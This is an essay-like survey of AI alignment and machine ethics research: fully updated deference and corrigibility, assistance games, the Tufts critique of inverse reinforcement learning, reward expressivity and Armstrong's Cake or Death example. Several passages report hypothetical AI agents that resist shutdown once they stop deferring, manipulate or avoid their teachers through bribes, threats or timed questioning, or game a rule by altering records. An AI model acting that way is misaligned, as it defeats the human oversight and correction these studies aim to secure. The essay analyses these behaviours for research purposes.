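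MIRI calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Once the robot has learned everything it can about what people want, it has no further reason to defer, and if it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist being switched off now. This matters only if its method of learning from people leads it to false conclusions about what they want. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is uncertain about the colour and interested in what people say about it, so it asks them, learns that the answer is red, then kills everyone and makes red paperclips.

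In an exchange with Yudkowsky that the blog also published, Russell answered that an AI could become certain of such a terrible goal only if its designers had initially given every other goal a probability of zero, which they should never do. He argued that an AI that begins with broad uncertainty will act cautiously and ask permission. He also denied that it could safely disable its off switch and just watch. Watching is an action too, and it isn't always harmless, since the robot might be blocking a railway line, for instance. Unless it is guaranteed to be harmless, the human may want to stop it, so the original theorem applies again.

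Yudkowsky replied that the AI would stop deferring, even while still uncertain, once it expected to learn too little to justify the trouble. It would then act on the average of the remaining possibilities. He thought any learning rule people currently know how to write would produce an average far from what they value. With the right rule, the AI would do what people want, but it still wouldn't let them edit the rule. In his view, Berkeley might be making progress toward an AI that never needs correcting, but not toward one that accepts correction.

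The blogger identified the central question as whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct, and did not take a side. Russell argued that even in that case, if the AI's final goal were only 0.1% off, so that people got 99.9% of what they could have had, they would still be far better off than without the AI. That is true, but it measures the error in the goal by its results. Russell had warned in 2014 that leaving a single variable out of a goal can ruin the outcome, so a goal that looks 99.9% right on paper may deliver far less than 99.9% of the value.

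Berkeley's own work supports MIRI on the narrower question of whether uncertainty alone keeps a machine correctable. Hadfield-Menell said in 2018 that a robot that learns over time should be expected to lose its incentive to accept oversight. Carey returned to the question with Tom Everitt in *Human Control* (2023), which proved that a CIRL robot shuts down when it should if four conditions hold. The robot must be able to work out the model's hidden variable from what it observes, be able to control whether it shuts down, and know what the human has observed, and the human must not ask for a shutdown when none is needed. These conditions are hard to meet when people want to switch a machine off because something has gone wrong.

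### Assistance games in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now usually call CIRL games "assistance games". Hadfield-Menell continued to work on them at MIT, where he became a professor in 2021. CHAI's *Two New AXRP Episodes* (2021) reports that a doctoral student at the Center interviewed him about the subject on the podcast AXRP that June, and that the next episode featured Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at MIRI.

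For years almost all the examples were tiny, because a robot that keeps track of every goal a person might have soon runs out of computing power. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to play a much larger assistance game, helping someone build a structure in Minecraft without being told what the structure is. People judged it considerably more helpful than an assistant trained to imitate human examples, and nearly as helpful as a human expert. The researchers also needed good models of how people respond to an assistant, and found that the best ones combined imitation of real players with a search through possible moves.

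They present the method as an alternative to the common practice of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, which can reward deception because raters can be fooled. In an assistance game, the score depends on what the person really wanted, so the AI gains nothing by fooling her. This partly answers MIRI's complaint, reported in the 2022 blog post, that nobody knew how to make modern neural networks play such games. But Yudkowsky had already granted that engineers can train systems to pursue clear goals in artificial worlds the programmers fully understand, and a Minecraft building task fits that description.

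*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) returned to small games and solved one class of them exactly. In its example, a person and a robot have stacked one block on another and will each add one more. The person wants both new blocks at the side, but the robot gives this only a 20% chance and otherwise expects that she wants one at the side and one on top. She places her block at the side. Someone who wanted both there would always do this, while someone who wanted one of each would do it half the time. An IRL robot therefore raises its estimate from 20% to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × ½), or 33%. Because this is still below half, it puts its block on top, which spoils her design. If she instead puts her block on top as a protest, the robot puts its own at the side and produces the same wrong shape. Whenever the robot's initial estimate is below a third, she cannot get the design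 she wants.

A pragmatic robot expects her to choose the move that will guide it best. If she wanted one block on top and one at the side, she could place hers on top and leave the side to the robot, so placing hers at the side must mean that she wants both there. The robot can infer this immediately, whatever it believed before, and she loses nothing by signalling this way.

Lazarski and Fisac call this robot "corrigible" and cite Wiener's 1960 article on why the property matters. They do not cite Soares and colleagues, and they use the word more narrowly, to mean that a person can steer the robot to any goal on its list. MIRI's definition also covers deception, off switches and any machines that the system builds, and it was meant for cases where the right goal is not on the list.

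Work on the original definition continues separately. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends the 2015 results on resistance to shutdown to a much wider class of agents, including ones that cannot see the whole state of the world. At a machine ethics workshop in January 2026, Nayebi (2026) restated the five conditions set out by Soares and colleagues.

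## Machine ethics at Tufts and its objection to learning values from behaviour

Berkeley's robots work out what a person wants mainly by watching what she does. Three researchers in the human-robot interaction laboratory at Tufts University doubted that a machine could learn ethics this way. They also worked in machine ethics, where researchers had long disagreed about whether designers should program morality into a machine or let the machine learn it.

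### Rules, learning and hybrids

In *Artificial morality* (2005), Colin Allen, Iva Smit and Wendell Wallach distinguished top-down, bottom-up and hybrid methods. A top-down designer programs the machine to follow a chosen moral theory or list of rules. A bottom-up designer has the machine learn from cases, feedback or trial and error. A hybrid combines the two.

The Andersons' robot, which has to decide whether to tell a doctor that a patient refuses her medicine, could work in any of these ways. A top-down version might always respect a refusal, which would be a bad rule if the missed dose could kill her. A bottom-up version could study what good nurses did in hundreds of such cases, but nobody could be sure what it had learned. A hybrid might start with duties to respect patients and to prevent harm, and learn from the cases how to weigh one duty against the other.

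In *Moral machines*, Wallach and Allen (2009) called the autonomous systems of their day "ethically blind" because they made decisions without explicit moral reasoning. Wallach and Allen thought a machine could do better without becoming a full moral agent. It could have "functional morality", the ability to notice when a situation matters morally and make an acceptable choice. Their chapter *Merging Top‐Down and Bottom‐Up* (2009) proposes Aristotle's virtues as a natural hybrid of the two approaches, since a designer can describe a virtue such as honesty in words while the machine acquires it through practice.

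At Tufts, Scheutz had already worked out with the psychologist Bertram Malle what a robot would need to be morally competent. *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?* lists five elements, including a system of norms and a moral vocabulary that lets the robot discuss those norms with people.

### Earlier arguments with the existential-risk side

Writers who worried about superintelligence had been criticising machine ethics for several years. Roman Yampolskiy subtitled a 2013 chapter "Why Machine Ethics Is a Wrong Approach", and he made a similar case with Joshua Fox in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (2014). They complained that most papers in the field dealt with machines no cleverer than people and only debated which school of ethics to build in. They argued that a superintelligence could get round any simple rule, and that the law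 would not restrain it because it would have no reason to fear punishment and would need nothing that people could offer in trade.

Yampolskiy and Fox wanted a machine that is stable and safe and has human-friendly values, preferably with a mathematical proof, rather than one that deliberates about right and wrong and reaches uncertain conclusions. Some machine ethicists had proposed a "moral Turing test", which a machine could pass by predicting how people answer moral questions. Yampolskiy and Fox thought that passing it would only show that the machine was good at prediction.

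In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) argued from the example of a genie that will enforce any moral principles it is given, throughout the universe and for ever. If it has to maximise pleasure, it fills the universe with tiny minds that each repeat one pleasant experience. If it has to minimise human suffering, it painlessly kills everyone. A rule against harming humans requires exact definitions of "harm" and "human". If the rule is separate from the machine's goals, the machine will treat it as an obstacle, and may delete it or build another machine that lacks it.

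They also rejected bottom-up learning, because a machine may pick up a coincidence in its examples, as in the parable of the hidden tanks. They suggested instead working out what people would want under better conditions, as in Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, but admitted that nobody knew how to do this or whose values to start from.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011) were friendlier to the field. Their draft handbook chapter, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, begins with a bank whose program turns down black mortgage applicants although nobody tells it their race. The program may be inferring race from their addresses. Bostrom and Yudkowsky want programs that take over such jobs to be transparent, predictable and hard to manipulate, and they want someone to answer for mistakes. Later they ask what would have happened if Archimedes had built a lasting mind with the morality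 of ancient Greece, which accepted slavery. They write that working out how people with flawed ethics could build a machine more ethical than themselves is "perhaps the ultimate challenge of machine ethics".

Blake, Stahl and Fairweather in turn criticised the Singularity Institute's plan for Friendly AI. In *Robot Ethics*, they judged its analysis insufficient and proposed another approach. The two sides had therefore read each other's work before the Tufts paper, but they were mostly discussing different kinds of machine.

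### What behaviour leaves out

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, a workshop paper written with US Navy funding, replied to research priorities proposed by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark. By their account, Russell and his co-authors thought written rules were too rigid and utility functions could not reproduce a body of law, so they suggested inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead. Arnold and colleagues saw some merit in this, because focusing on what a machine does avoids fruitless arguments about whether it is conscious or has rights. But they thought that people judge an act by intentions, reasons, norms and counterfactuals, and that the act alone reveals too little about any of these.

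In their example, someone opens a fire hydrant. An observer sees her turn the same valve whatever her intention, her reason, the norms that apply and the alternatives she had. Whether she meant to flood the street affects which consequences people hold her responsible for. Her reason may be to put out a fire or to cool down the neighbourhood's children in a heat wave. A norm may forbid it, such as an emergency limit on water use during a drought. The counterfactual questions are what else she could have done and whether she would have opened the hydrant if there had been no fire.

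People can also follow the same norm by behaving differently. When a patient is in pain, one person might call a nurse, while another might rush over and hold the patient's hand. A robot that compared only their movements would find a contradiction, although both people are following the norm of attending to someone in pain.

Arnold and colleagues cared most about whether a robot could explain what it did. A robot might learn to connect the words "standing in line" with the right behaviour, but someone who asks what it is doing may want to know that it needs a ticket, or how a line works. Riedl and Harrison's agent would wait in line at the pharmacy if enough storytellers mentioned waiting, but it could not have given either answer. Arnold and colleagues wanted people to be able to question and correct a robot while it is acting, before a small mistake becomes a larger one.

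This argument works better as a point about accountability than as one about learning. IRL does more than copy movements, because it infers a reward function, which is a guess at a person's reasons. If the robot concludes that the letter carrier dislikes stepping on the flowers, it can also make the simple counterfactual prediction that she would walk straight across an empty bed. But it has no way to tell her its conclusion, or to understand her if she says the conclusion is wrong.

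The reasons people give can mislead a robot too. Muehlhauser and Helm describe an experiment in which men looked at photographs of two women and chose the more attractive face. The researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to give a man the other photograph, then asked him to explain his choice. Very few noticed, and the rest readily explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected.

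### ShopWorld

The paper's first technical objection concerns learning from bad examples. In ShopWorld, a simulated shop, an agent can pick up a trinket, put it down, buy it or leave. The trinket is worth 60 to the agent and costs 30, and an agent caught stealing receives a penalty of 100. Each step in the shop also carries a penalty of 0.1, small enough to ignore here.

Buying the trinket earns 60 − 30 = 30. If the chance of being caught is *p*, stealing earns 60 − 100*p* on average. Stealing is therefore better when

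60 − 100*p* > 30, or *p* < 0.3.

If the shop catches one thief in ten, stealing is worth 50, and an ordinary reinforcement learner will learn to steal. If the price rises above 60, buying is no longer worthwhile, and stealing is better than leaving empty-handed until the chance of being caught reaches 0.6. Arnold and colleagues wrote that an IRL agent that learns by watching such thieves "will surely learn to shoplift as well".

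They acknowledged that any method of learning morality by observation has this problem, and argued that IRL makes it worse because its results are hard to inspect and correct. In Berkeley's version, the robot tries to help the person achieve their goals instead of acquiring the same goals for itself, but a robot devoted to a thief would still help him steal from the shopkeeper. A better reply is Russell's point that people leave a record of their actions and of what they think of one another's actions. A robot that also observed shopkeepers, courts and angry customers would have evidence that people disapprove of theft. It would then need some way to decide whose view counts, which it could not learn from the thief's behaviour.

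The same worry arose when researchers began to train machines on social norms. Olson, at Northwestern University, argues that purely empirical systems have to "get lucky with ethical inputs" and wants designers to add moral guard rails that do not depend on what the machine observes.

Arnold and colleagues also pointed out that an IRL agent cannot control which situations it sees. People have norms partly so that they don't have to learn everything by trying it, and a robot should not have to stab someone, or watch a stabbing, to learn that stabbing is wrong.

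### Three states and two norms

Their most precise objection is that the reward functions IRL infers cannot depend on how the agent reached its current state. The standard mathematics of reinforcement learning assumes the Markov property, which means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action taken. The inferred reward functions likewise depend only on the state and the action.

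The paper proves that this is a real limit with an abstract example of three states, which we can picture as places in the letter-carrying robot's courtyard. The robot starts at the gate (*s*<sub>0</sub>). It can move from there only to the middle (*s*<sub>1</sub>). In the middle it can choose *a*<sub>1</sub>, which takes it to the door (*s*<sub>2</sub>), or *a*<sub>2</sub>, which takes it back to the gate. From the door it can only return to the middle. It has to obey two norms:

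- after the gate, it must go to the middle and then to the door;
- after the door, it must go to the middle and then not to the door.

A robot that obeys both goes back and forth between the gate and the door forever. Each time it reaches the middle, it has to do the opposite of what it did there last time.

For any reward function over these three states, let *x* be the most reward the robot can expect in the long run if it chooses *a*<sub>1</sub> in the middle, and *y* the most if it chooses *a*<sub>2</sub>. Neither number depends on where the robot came from. The norms require *x* > *y* when it came from the gate and *y* > *x* when it came from the door, and these cannot both be true. If *x* and *y* are equal, the robot has no reason to prefer obeying the norms to breaking them. So no reward function over these states can capture both norms.

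Arnold and colleagues say that any fixed choice in the middle will break the norms half the time. This is true if the robot keeps facing the situations that the obedient robot faced. The robot does worse when its own choices determine the situations it faces. If it always chooses the door, its first trip is correct, but afterwards it moves between the middle and the door and breaks a norm on every visit to the middle. If it always chooses the gate, it never reaches the door. Tossing a coin would make it right half the time.

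The paper acknowledges that the problem can be fixed by treating "in the middle, coming from the gate" and "in the middle, coming from the door" as separate states and rewarding the right choice in each. Riedl and Harrison had already done something similar when they let their agent keep track of its place in a story. The inference method, however, does not determine which parts of the past to record. Recording everything would cover every possible norm, but the agent would never be in the same state twice and could not apply what it had learned. With four possible moves at each step, there are more than a million possible histories after ten steps.

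### What rewards can express

Later mathematical work supports the general point. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proved that no Markov reward function can express certain tasks, even for agents that need no memory. David Abel and Michael Littman both worked on that paper. In 2016 they and James MacGlashan had proposed using reinforcement learning for ethical decisions, a proposal the Tufts paper also criticised.

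One of their examples is a robot on a grid that must always move in the same direction, whether north, south, east or west. If all four of these policies earn the highest possible reward, then every direction must be a best choice in every square, so a robot that keeps changing direction earns just as much. When the researchers generated tasks at random in small environments, nearly every setting they tried included some tasks that no reward function could express. They also found an efficient procedure that takes a task and an environment and either produces a suitable reward function or reports that none exists.

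*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the exact condition for one kind of task, in which the best policies must be those in a given set and no others. It must be possible to list the acceptable actions for each state separately, and every policy that follows the lists must be acceptable. The grid robot fails this test because its acceptable direction in one square depends on its direction in the others. The courtyard robot has a similar difficulty because what it may do in the middle depends on where it has been.

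Several reward functions together can express more than a single one can. Miura (2023) proved in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that they can characterise any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. That would solve the grid problem but not the courtyard one, where the robot still has to remember something its state leaves out.

Abel and colleagues excluded rewards that depend on history, partly because they doubted that an agent could learn from them when the number of histories grows so fast. The Tufts researchers shared this concern. Some alignment researchers, including Everitt and Hutter in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (2018), studied agents that take their whole history into account. The three-state proof does not apply to such agents, though building one that can do the necessary calculations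 remains hard.

### Norms as limits on a learner

Arnold and colleagues proposed a hybrid in which the agent still learns from rewards, but norms written in logic limit what it may do. A simple norm makes an action or state of affairs obligatory, permitted or forbidden under a given condition. The agent seeks the most reward among the options that best satisfy the norms.

Their illustration is a grid of nine squares with goals in the two upper corners. The upper-left goal is easier to reach and may be worth more, but a norm forbids it, so the agent learns to go to the upper right. In ShopWorld, a norm against leaving with a trinket it hasn't paid for would make the agent buy the trinket even if nobody ever caught thieves. Riedl and Harrison's agent had no such norm and only lost points for theft.

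For norms that involve memory, they used temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. A program can turn such a norm into an automaton, a simple device that tracks only as much history as the norm requires. For the courtyard, the automaton has to remember only whether the robot last left the gate or the door. Combining it with the map splits the middle of the courtyard into two states, as the earlier repair did. A reward function over this larger map would also work. The disagreement is therefore more about how the machine finds out what to remember than about whether to use rewards.

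A robot could receive norms as instructions in ordinary language or infer them from behaviour, as IRL infers rewards, so programmers would not have to write every norm by hand. *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) compared this "norm inference" with IRL.

They simulated a robot that must care for a patient if and only if her latest signal gave consent. She gives or withdraws consent only occasionally, and the state records each signal only when she gives it. A program that followed the rule produced 30 demonstrations of 30 steps each, and an IRL agent learned from them. In each of 500 trials, the IRL agent acted wrongly on 30% to 70% of its steps.

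An obvious objection is that the designers should have included her current wishes in the state. Kasenberg and colleagues replied that designers who know which facts a norm will depend on practically know the norm already, so the robot would have nothing left to learn. This is a good reply for a robot that must learn unfamiliar norms, but anyone designing a care robot would think to include consent.

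The comparison is also uneven, because they did not show norm inference learning the consent rule. They said it could in principle, but would take a long time. They instead tested whether it could learn from an agent that was following rewards in a small grid, and in many cases following the norms it found earned nearly as much reward as the original agent did. They also admitted that someone has to supply the method's basic propositions, such as "consent given".

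Kasenberg and colleagues mentioned one other solution, a neural network that learns what to remember, but thought it might be too hard to interpret for use in ethics. Chatbot developers have since used a similar approach. The network processes the conversation so far, and in training, a reward model can score its answer based on the whole conversation. This has made history much easier to handle than the Tufts researchers expected, although the network's memory is hard to interpret, as they feared.

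### Later hybrids

Hybrid approaches have become common. *Learning Machine Morality* (2023) argues for them in general and describes three kinds: rewards based on moral theories, systems guided by written principles, and learning under safety constraints.

In *HAVA*, Varys, Cerutti and colleagues (2025) treat laws and safety rules as strict limits and learn unwritten social norms from data. Their agent has a "reputation" between 0 and 1, which falls when it breaks a norm and recovers over time if it behaves well. The program multiplies the agent's positive rewards by this number and increases its penalties when the number is low. The reputation is part of the state, so the agent has a one-number summary of its past conduct.

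In their simplest test, an agent earns 100 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for each other step, and there is a social norm against going on the lawn. The researchers compared the total reward from three routes, discounting later rewards slightly.

| Steps to regain a full reputation | Route that breaks the norm most | Route that breaks it less | Route around the lawn |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 86 | 76 | 67 |
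| 5 | 15 | 75 | 67 |
| 9 | −8 | 27 | 67 |

If forgiveness takes four steps, an agent that commits the worst offence has regained its reputation by the time it reaches the goal, so crossing the lawn earns the most reward. If it takes five, that agent arrives with only about a quarter of its reputation and loses most of the reward, but the milder offence still earns more than going round. The agent goes round only if forgiveness is slower still. The designers therefore still have to choose the right number of steps, much as Harrison and Riedl had to choose how many points to give for following a story.

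A limit on actions can also fail because of its wording. A shop robot that must not leave with an unpaid trinket could obey by altering the sales record, if it were able to. Muehlhauser and Helm's objection that a powerful machine would treat outside rules as obstacles applies to the machines they were worried about, though hardly to an agent in a nine-square grid. Even for ordinary robots, Arnold and Scheutz later wrote in *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, neither logic-based nor data-based methods in their own field of machine ethics had dealt with the "spirit" of a norm, which a rigid reading often misses.

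### Alignment researchers with the same doubt

Arnold and colleagues noted that some advocates of alignment also had doubts about learning values from observation, and cited Soares's paper on value learning. But Soares's doubt was different from theirs. When he wrote that existing versions of IRL "do not capture the full problem", he was worried about a machine that satisfies its operator with a false report, and he did not require the machine to justify itself to her.

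*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, by Mindermann and Armstrong, raised a more basic doubt. Behaviour depends on both what people want and how well they pursue it, and an observer who knows neither cannot separate them. Someone who loses every game of chess may be trying to win and playing badly, or trying to lose and succeeding. Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem. Armstrong worked at FHI, so this criticism of learning from behaviour came from the existential-risk side.

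Researchers there had turned to learning values from behaviour because, as *What is ambitious value learning?* explains, writing down a good goal by hand looked even less likely to work. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) offers a more recent answer. It argues that people's values have a rational structure, so a machine can infer some of them from others. If it knows that the letter carrier loves gardens, it can guess that she would mind trampled flowers without ever having seen her near any. This supplies some of the reasons that Arnold and colleagues found missing, though the machine still has to guess them.

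### Ethics or confinement

Arnold and colleagues also complained that the success of machine learning had turned researchers away from building ethics into a system and towards "constraining the system from the outside" so that it could not escape and do damage. They included alignment, safety engineering and containment in this shift, and thought many of these projects made machine ethics secondary to the need for safe, confined, self-improving systems.

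The writers they had in mind would have disputed this. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, whose chapter the Tufts paper cites when it mentions existential threats, wrote that "Ethical cognition itself must be taken as a subject matter of engineering." Yampolskiy had designed a protocol for confining an AI. People would ask it only safe questions, such as which of two possible cancer cures to test first, when scientists could test both without its help. Bad advice would then waste time but could not trick anyone. Even so, he did not expect confinement to last, and he and Fox called any such confinement "a stopgap measure". Muehlhauser and Helm expected rules imposed from outside to fail, so they wanted human values built into the machine's goals.

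So the charge of confinement is mostly wrong about these authors' aims, though MIRI's 2016 agenda, which the Tufts paper also cites, does include several ways to limit the harm a machine with an imperfect goal could do. The complaint is fairer if it is about moral reasoning. Yampolskiy and Fox explicitly did not want a machine that deliberates about ethics, whereas Arnold and colleagues thought a robot had to be able to give reasons to be ethical. There was some common ground, since Muehlhauser and Helm concluded that a machine's goals "must be explicit to be safe", and cited work by logic-based machine ethicists in support.

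The Tufts researchers accepted that a machine can learn the wrong goals but did not adopt the rest of Bostrom's argument. They attributed predictions of existential threats to others, and in 2018 they preferred not to see AI as "a monolith that will either doom or save humanity". Their examples involved a shop, a hospital patient and a queue.

### Two overlapping fields

Researchers still disagree about how machine ethics and alignment are related. Varys and colleagues call value alignment a task within machine ethics. An article on the website AIhub presents machine ethics as one answer to the value alignment problem. Vishwanath and Slavkovik's 2025 position paper, *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?*, treats the two as separate fields that overlap where both try to make AI agents behave ethically.

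According to Vishwanath and Slavkovik, machine ethicists draw on moral philosophy and try to build moral theories into machines, while alignment researchers try to make machines do what people intend. Alignment researchers borrow from political philosophy, for example by looking for principles on which people with different beliefs can agree. Each approach has a weakness that the other might help with. Machine ethicists have no moral theory that philosophers agree on, and the consensus that alignment researchers look for depends on whom it includes and can change quickly. Vishwanath and Slavkovik suggest that alignment researchers could add norms written in logic to what they learn from people, which is close to the Tufts proposal of 2017. They think neither field is closer than the other to ensuring that machines behave ethically.

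Some projects now belong to both machine ethics and alignment. Delphi is a model that predicts the moral judgements of American participants. Its creators say it is based on John Rawls's philosophy, but critics complained that the creators left out what Rawls meant by justice. Slavkovik also co-wrote *Metanormative Theory for RL Based Moral Agents*, a 2026 paper that treats machine ethics and alignment as "overlapping disciplines" and observes that researchers in both increasingly use reinforcement learning without drawing on moral philosophy.

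## The AAAI workshops on AI, ethics and society

The Tufts critique first appeared at a one-day workshop in San Francisco in February 2017, the third on AI and ethics at AAAI's annual conference. The first, in Austin in January 2015, included MIRI's paper on corrigibility, and the second, in Phoenix in February 2016, included Riedl and Harrison's paper on stories. The two communities published at the same workshops in these years, but they may not have read each other's work, so the papers are better evidence of contact than the programmes.

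### Who published

Toby Walsh, a computer scientist in Australia, edited the 2015 proceedings and chaired the next two workshops. The computer science bibliography dblp lists 14 papers for 2015. People at MIRI or FHI wrote three of them, including "Corrigibility". In the other two, Stuart Armstrong of FHI discussed agents that learn their values, and Kaj Sotala of MIRI discussed how a safe AI might learn concepts. Bill Hibbard, whose happiness recogniser Soares had criticised, also contributed a paper. So did the physicist Max Tegmark, who used Yudkowsky's term "Friendly" in his title. Most of the other papers were about machine ethics. The Andersons presented their work on medical robots, and an Italian group asked whether a system may lie to persuade someone.

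One of the machine ethicists described the day in *1st International Conference on AI and Ethics* (University of Liverpool, 2015). The Liverpool group had worked on a robot that will deliberately bump into a person to stop him from falling into a hole. A separate "ethical layer" removes the options that would let him fall, and the researchers proved mathematically that the layer filters choices as the programmer intended. Others at the workshop doubted that such a layer would work in more complex situations, and many preferred an agent that scores every option with a single utility function. The speaker objected that, during training, such an agent might avoid situations in which a human trainer would make it choose a lower-scoring option. The account cites "Corrigibility" for this problem, so at least one machine ethicist was using MIRI's argument within weeks.

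Seven academics edited the 2016 proceedings: Blai Bonet, Sven Koenig, Benjamin Kuipers, Illah Nourbakhsh, Stuart Russell, Moshe Vardi and Walsh. Of the seven, Russell had the closest ties to the rationalist community. According to rankdblp, a copy of the same bibliography, the volume contains 11 papers.

People affiliated with MIRI wrote three of the papers. Jessica Taylor, a research fellow there, and Sotala, a research associate, wrote one each. Nate Soares, MIRI's director, wrote the third, *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a doctoral student at Berkeley. The paper put Omohundro's argument about the chess robot into mathematical form.

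Two more authors worked on the community's questions at universities. Roman Yampolskiy, at Louisville, classified the ways an AI could become dangerous, and Miles Brundage, at Arizona State, wrote about modelling progress in AI. Brundage had moved to Oxford by the time he helped organise the 2017 workshop, so counting him under Oxford would overstate the rationalists' share of the 2016 volume.

University researchers elsewhere in computer science wrote the remaining six:

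- Kuipers at Michigan, on human-like morality for robots;
- Riedl and Harrison at Georgia Tech, on learning from stories;
- Michael Littman's group at Brown, on ethics as reinforcement learning;
- Matthias Scheutz's group at Tufts, on relationships between people and robots;
- a group at New York University, on games between people and superintelligent machines; and
- Judy Goldsmith of Kentucky and two colleagues, on teaching ethics with E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops".

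The programme mixed the groups. Kuipers and Taylor spoke in the same opening session, and Riedl and Harrison showed their poster alongside Sotala's and that of Benson-Tilsen and Soares. Later that morning, Walsh spoke on why the technological singularity may never happen, in the same session as Yampolskiy's talk on dangerous AI. In the afternoon, recipients of Future of Life Institute grants gave a series of short talks put together by the institute's Richard Mallah, according to Albrecht, Bouchard and colleagues (2016), in *Reports of the 2016 AAAI Workshop Program*. The institute's schedule lists 13 speakers, including Russell, Benja Fallenstein of MIRI, Paul Christiano and the roboticist Manuela Veloso.

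None of the ten papers at the 2017 workshop came from the MIRI and FHI researchers who had contributed earlier, although Yampolskiy co-wrote one on safety standards and the Berkeley group presented the Off-Switch Game. The phrase "value alignment" was still in use. Russell, Scheutz and Vincent Conitzer of Duke University sat with Walsh on the closing panel, "Value Alignment: what and how?", according to AAAI's *3rd International Workshop on AI, Ethics and Society*. The Tufts group had presented its criticism of Russell's approach in the session before.

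Across the three years, nobody from MIRI or FHI co-wrote a paper with anyone from the groups at Georgia Tech, Tufts or Brown. The clearest contact came when one group used another's example.

### Cake or Death

An agent that learns its values while it works already has some values, and these affect what it wants to learn. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, worried that such an agent would manipulate its teachers. It could question people when they are tired, phrase its questions to get the answers it wants, or use bribes and threats.

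He illustrated the problem with "Cake or Death", named after a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. An agent is unsure whether it ought to bake cakes for people or kill them, and gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. It can bake one cake or kill three people. It can also ask someone first which it ought to do, and the answer will remove its uncertainty.

In the naive version, the agent judges its possible future actions by its current values. If it asks and the answer is "cake", it will bake one cake, which is worth 0.5 under its current, divided values. If the answer is "death", it will kill three people, which is worth 1.5 under the same values. Asking is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1. If it doesn't ask, it will kill three people straight away, which is worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask.

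The obvious repair is to judge each outcome by the values that are correct in that outcome. Armstrong's agent chooses the action *a* that maximises

Σ<sub>w</sub> P(*w* | *e*, *a*) Σ<sub>u</sub> *u*(*w*) P(C(*u*) | *w*)

Here *w* is a possible world, *e* is the evidence so far, *u* is a possible utility function, and C(*u*) means that *u* is the correct one. Asking is now worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so the agent asks.

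But a subtler version of the problem remains. Suppose the agent has worked out that the answer will be "cake", but its values stay evenly divided between cake and death until someone tells it. If it asks, it will have to bake one cake, worth 1. If it avoids asking, it can still cause three deaths, which it values at 1.5. Armstrong compares this to plausible deniability. If cakes were the easier option, the agent would instead scheme to get the answer.

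An agent that expects to change its mind in a particular direction should have changed it already. Armstrong turned this into a condition he called "conservation of expected ethics", under which no action may shift the agent's average expectation about which values are correct. He adapted it from a rule about evidence, and credited a LessWrong post with first stating the rule in those terms. But an agent can meet this condition and still avoid information. For example, an agent might consider cake and death equally likely to be right, and be able to make three of one or one of the other, without yet knowing which is easier to make. It will avoid anyone who might say "the moral option is the hard one", because hearing that would cut its expected score from 1.5 to 1 without changing those odds. The condition therefore has to hold given any fact the agent might learn.

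Armstrong did not know how to build general agents that meet this requirement, so he also proposed an agent based on utility indifference, his remedy in the corrigibility paper. Indifference removes the agent's reason to manipulate a teacher, but also its reason to seek one out.

### Brown's answer

A year later, *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making* (Abel, MacGlashan and Littman, 2016) took the Cake or Death example directly from Armstrong. The example came from a comedian and reached the Brown group through an existential-risk institute. Contributors to LessWrong also discussed it, in *Value Loading*. The Brown group treated it as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a problem in which part of the state is hidden. Berkeley's researchers also reduced their game between a human and a robot to a POMDP.

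Here the hidden part is the correct ethics. Either cake is right or death is right, and that fact determines both the agent's reward and the answer it will get. There are three strategies to compare:

| Strategy | If cake is right | If death is right | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bake at once | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Kill at once | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Ask, then do what is right | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The agent asks because it cannot make its goal easier by staying ignorant. Its goal stays the same, and only its beliefs about what the goal rewards can change. The subtler problem also disappears. The hidden fact determines the answer, so an agent that expects to hear "cake" must already believe that cake is right, and it then places no value on killing.

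This meets Armstrong's requirement by construction, but the agent now needs an accurate model of its teacher. In the toy problem the companion always tells the truth, so the best strategy includes killing three people if he says "death". A real agent would need to know how far to trust an answer. Abel and colleagues hoped that inverse reinforcement learning and research on human feedback would provide that knowledge. A wrong model of the teacher could do as much damage as the sign error in Carey's reply to Berkeley.

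Their second dilemma, Burning Room, extends one by Gordon Briggs and Scheutz about a robot that may have to refuse an order. Someone sends a robot to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire. The robot doesn't know whether its owner cares more about the object or about the robot. If there is a fire, the short route through it has a 70% chance of destroying the robot. The long route is safe for the robot, but there is a 5% chance that the object will burn before the robot arrives. The robot's reward is 10 for a quick delivery and 6 for a slow one, and asking its owner reduces the reward by 0.5.

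Abel and colleagues concluded that the robot should take the short way if there is no fire, and ask if there is one. The second conclusion is less secure than they made it sound. They valued the long way at 5.7, and the short way at 6.5 if the owner prefers the object and −11 if she prefers the robot. If both preferences are equally likely, asking is worth (6.5 + 5.7) ÷ 2 − 0.5 = 5.6, slightly less than going the long way. However, their figure of 5.7 leaves out the 10-point penalty they had set for losing the object. With the penalty, the long way is worth 5.2 and asking 5.35, so asking is slightly better, as they concluded.

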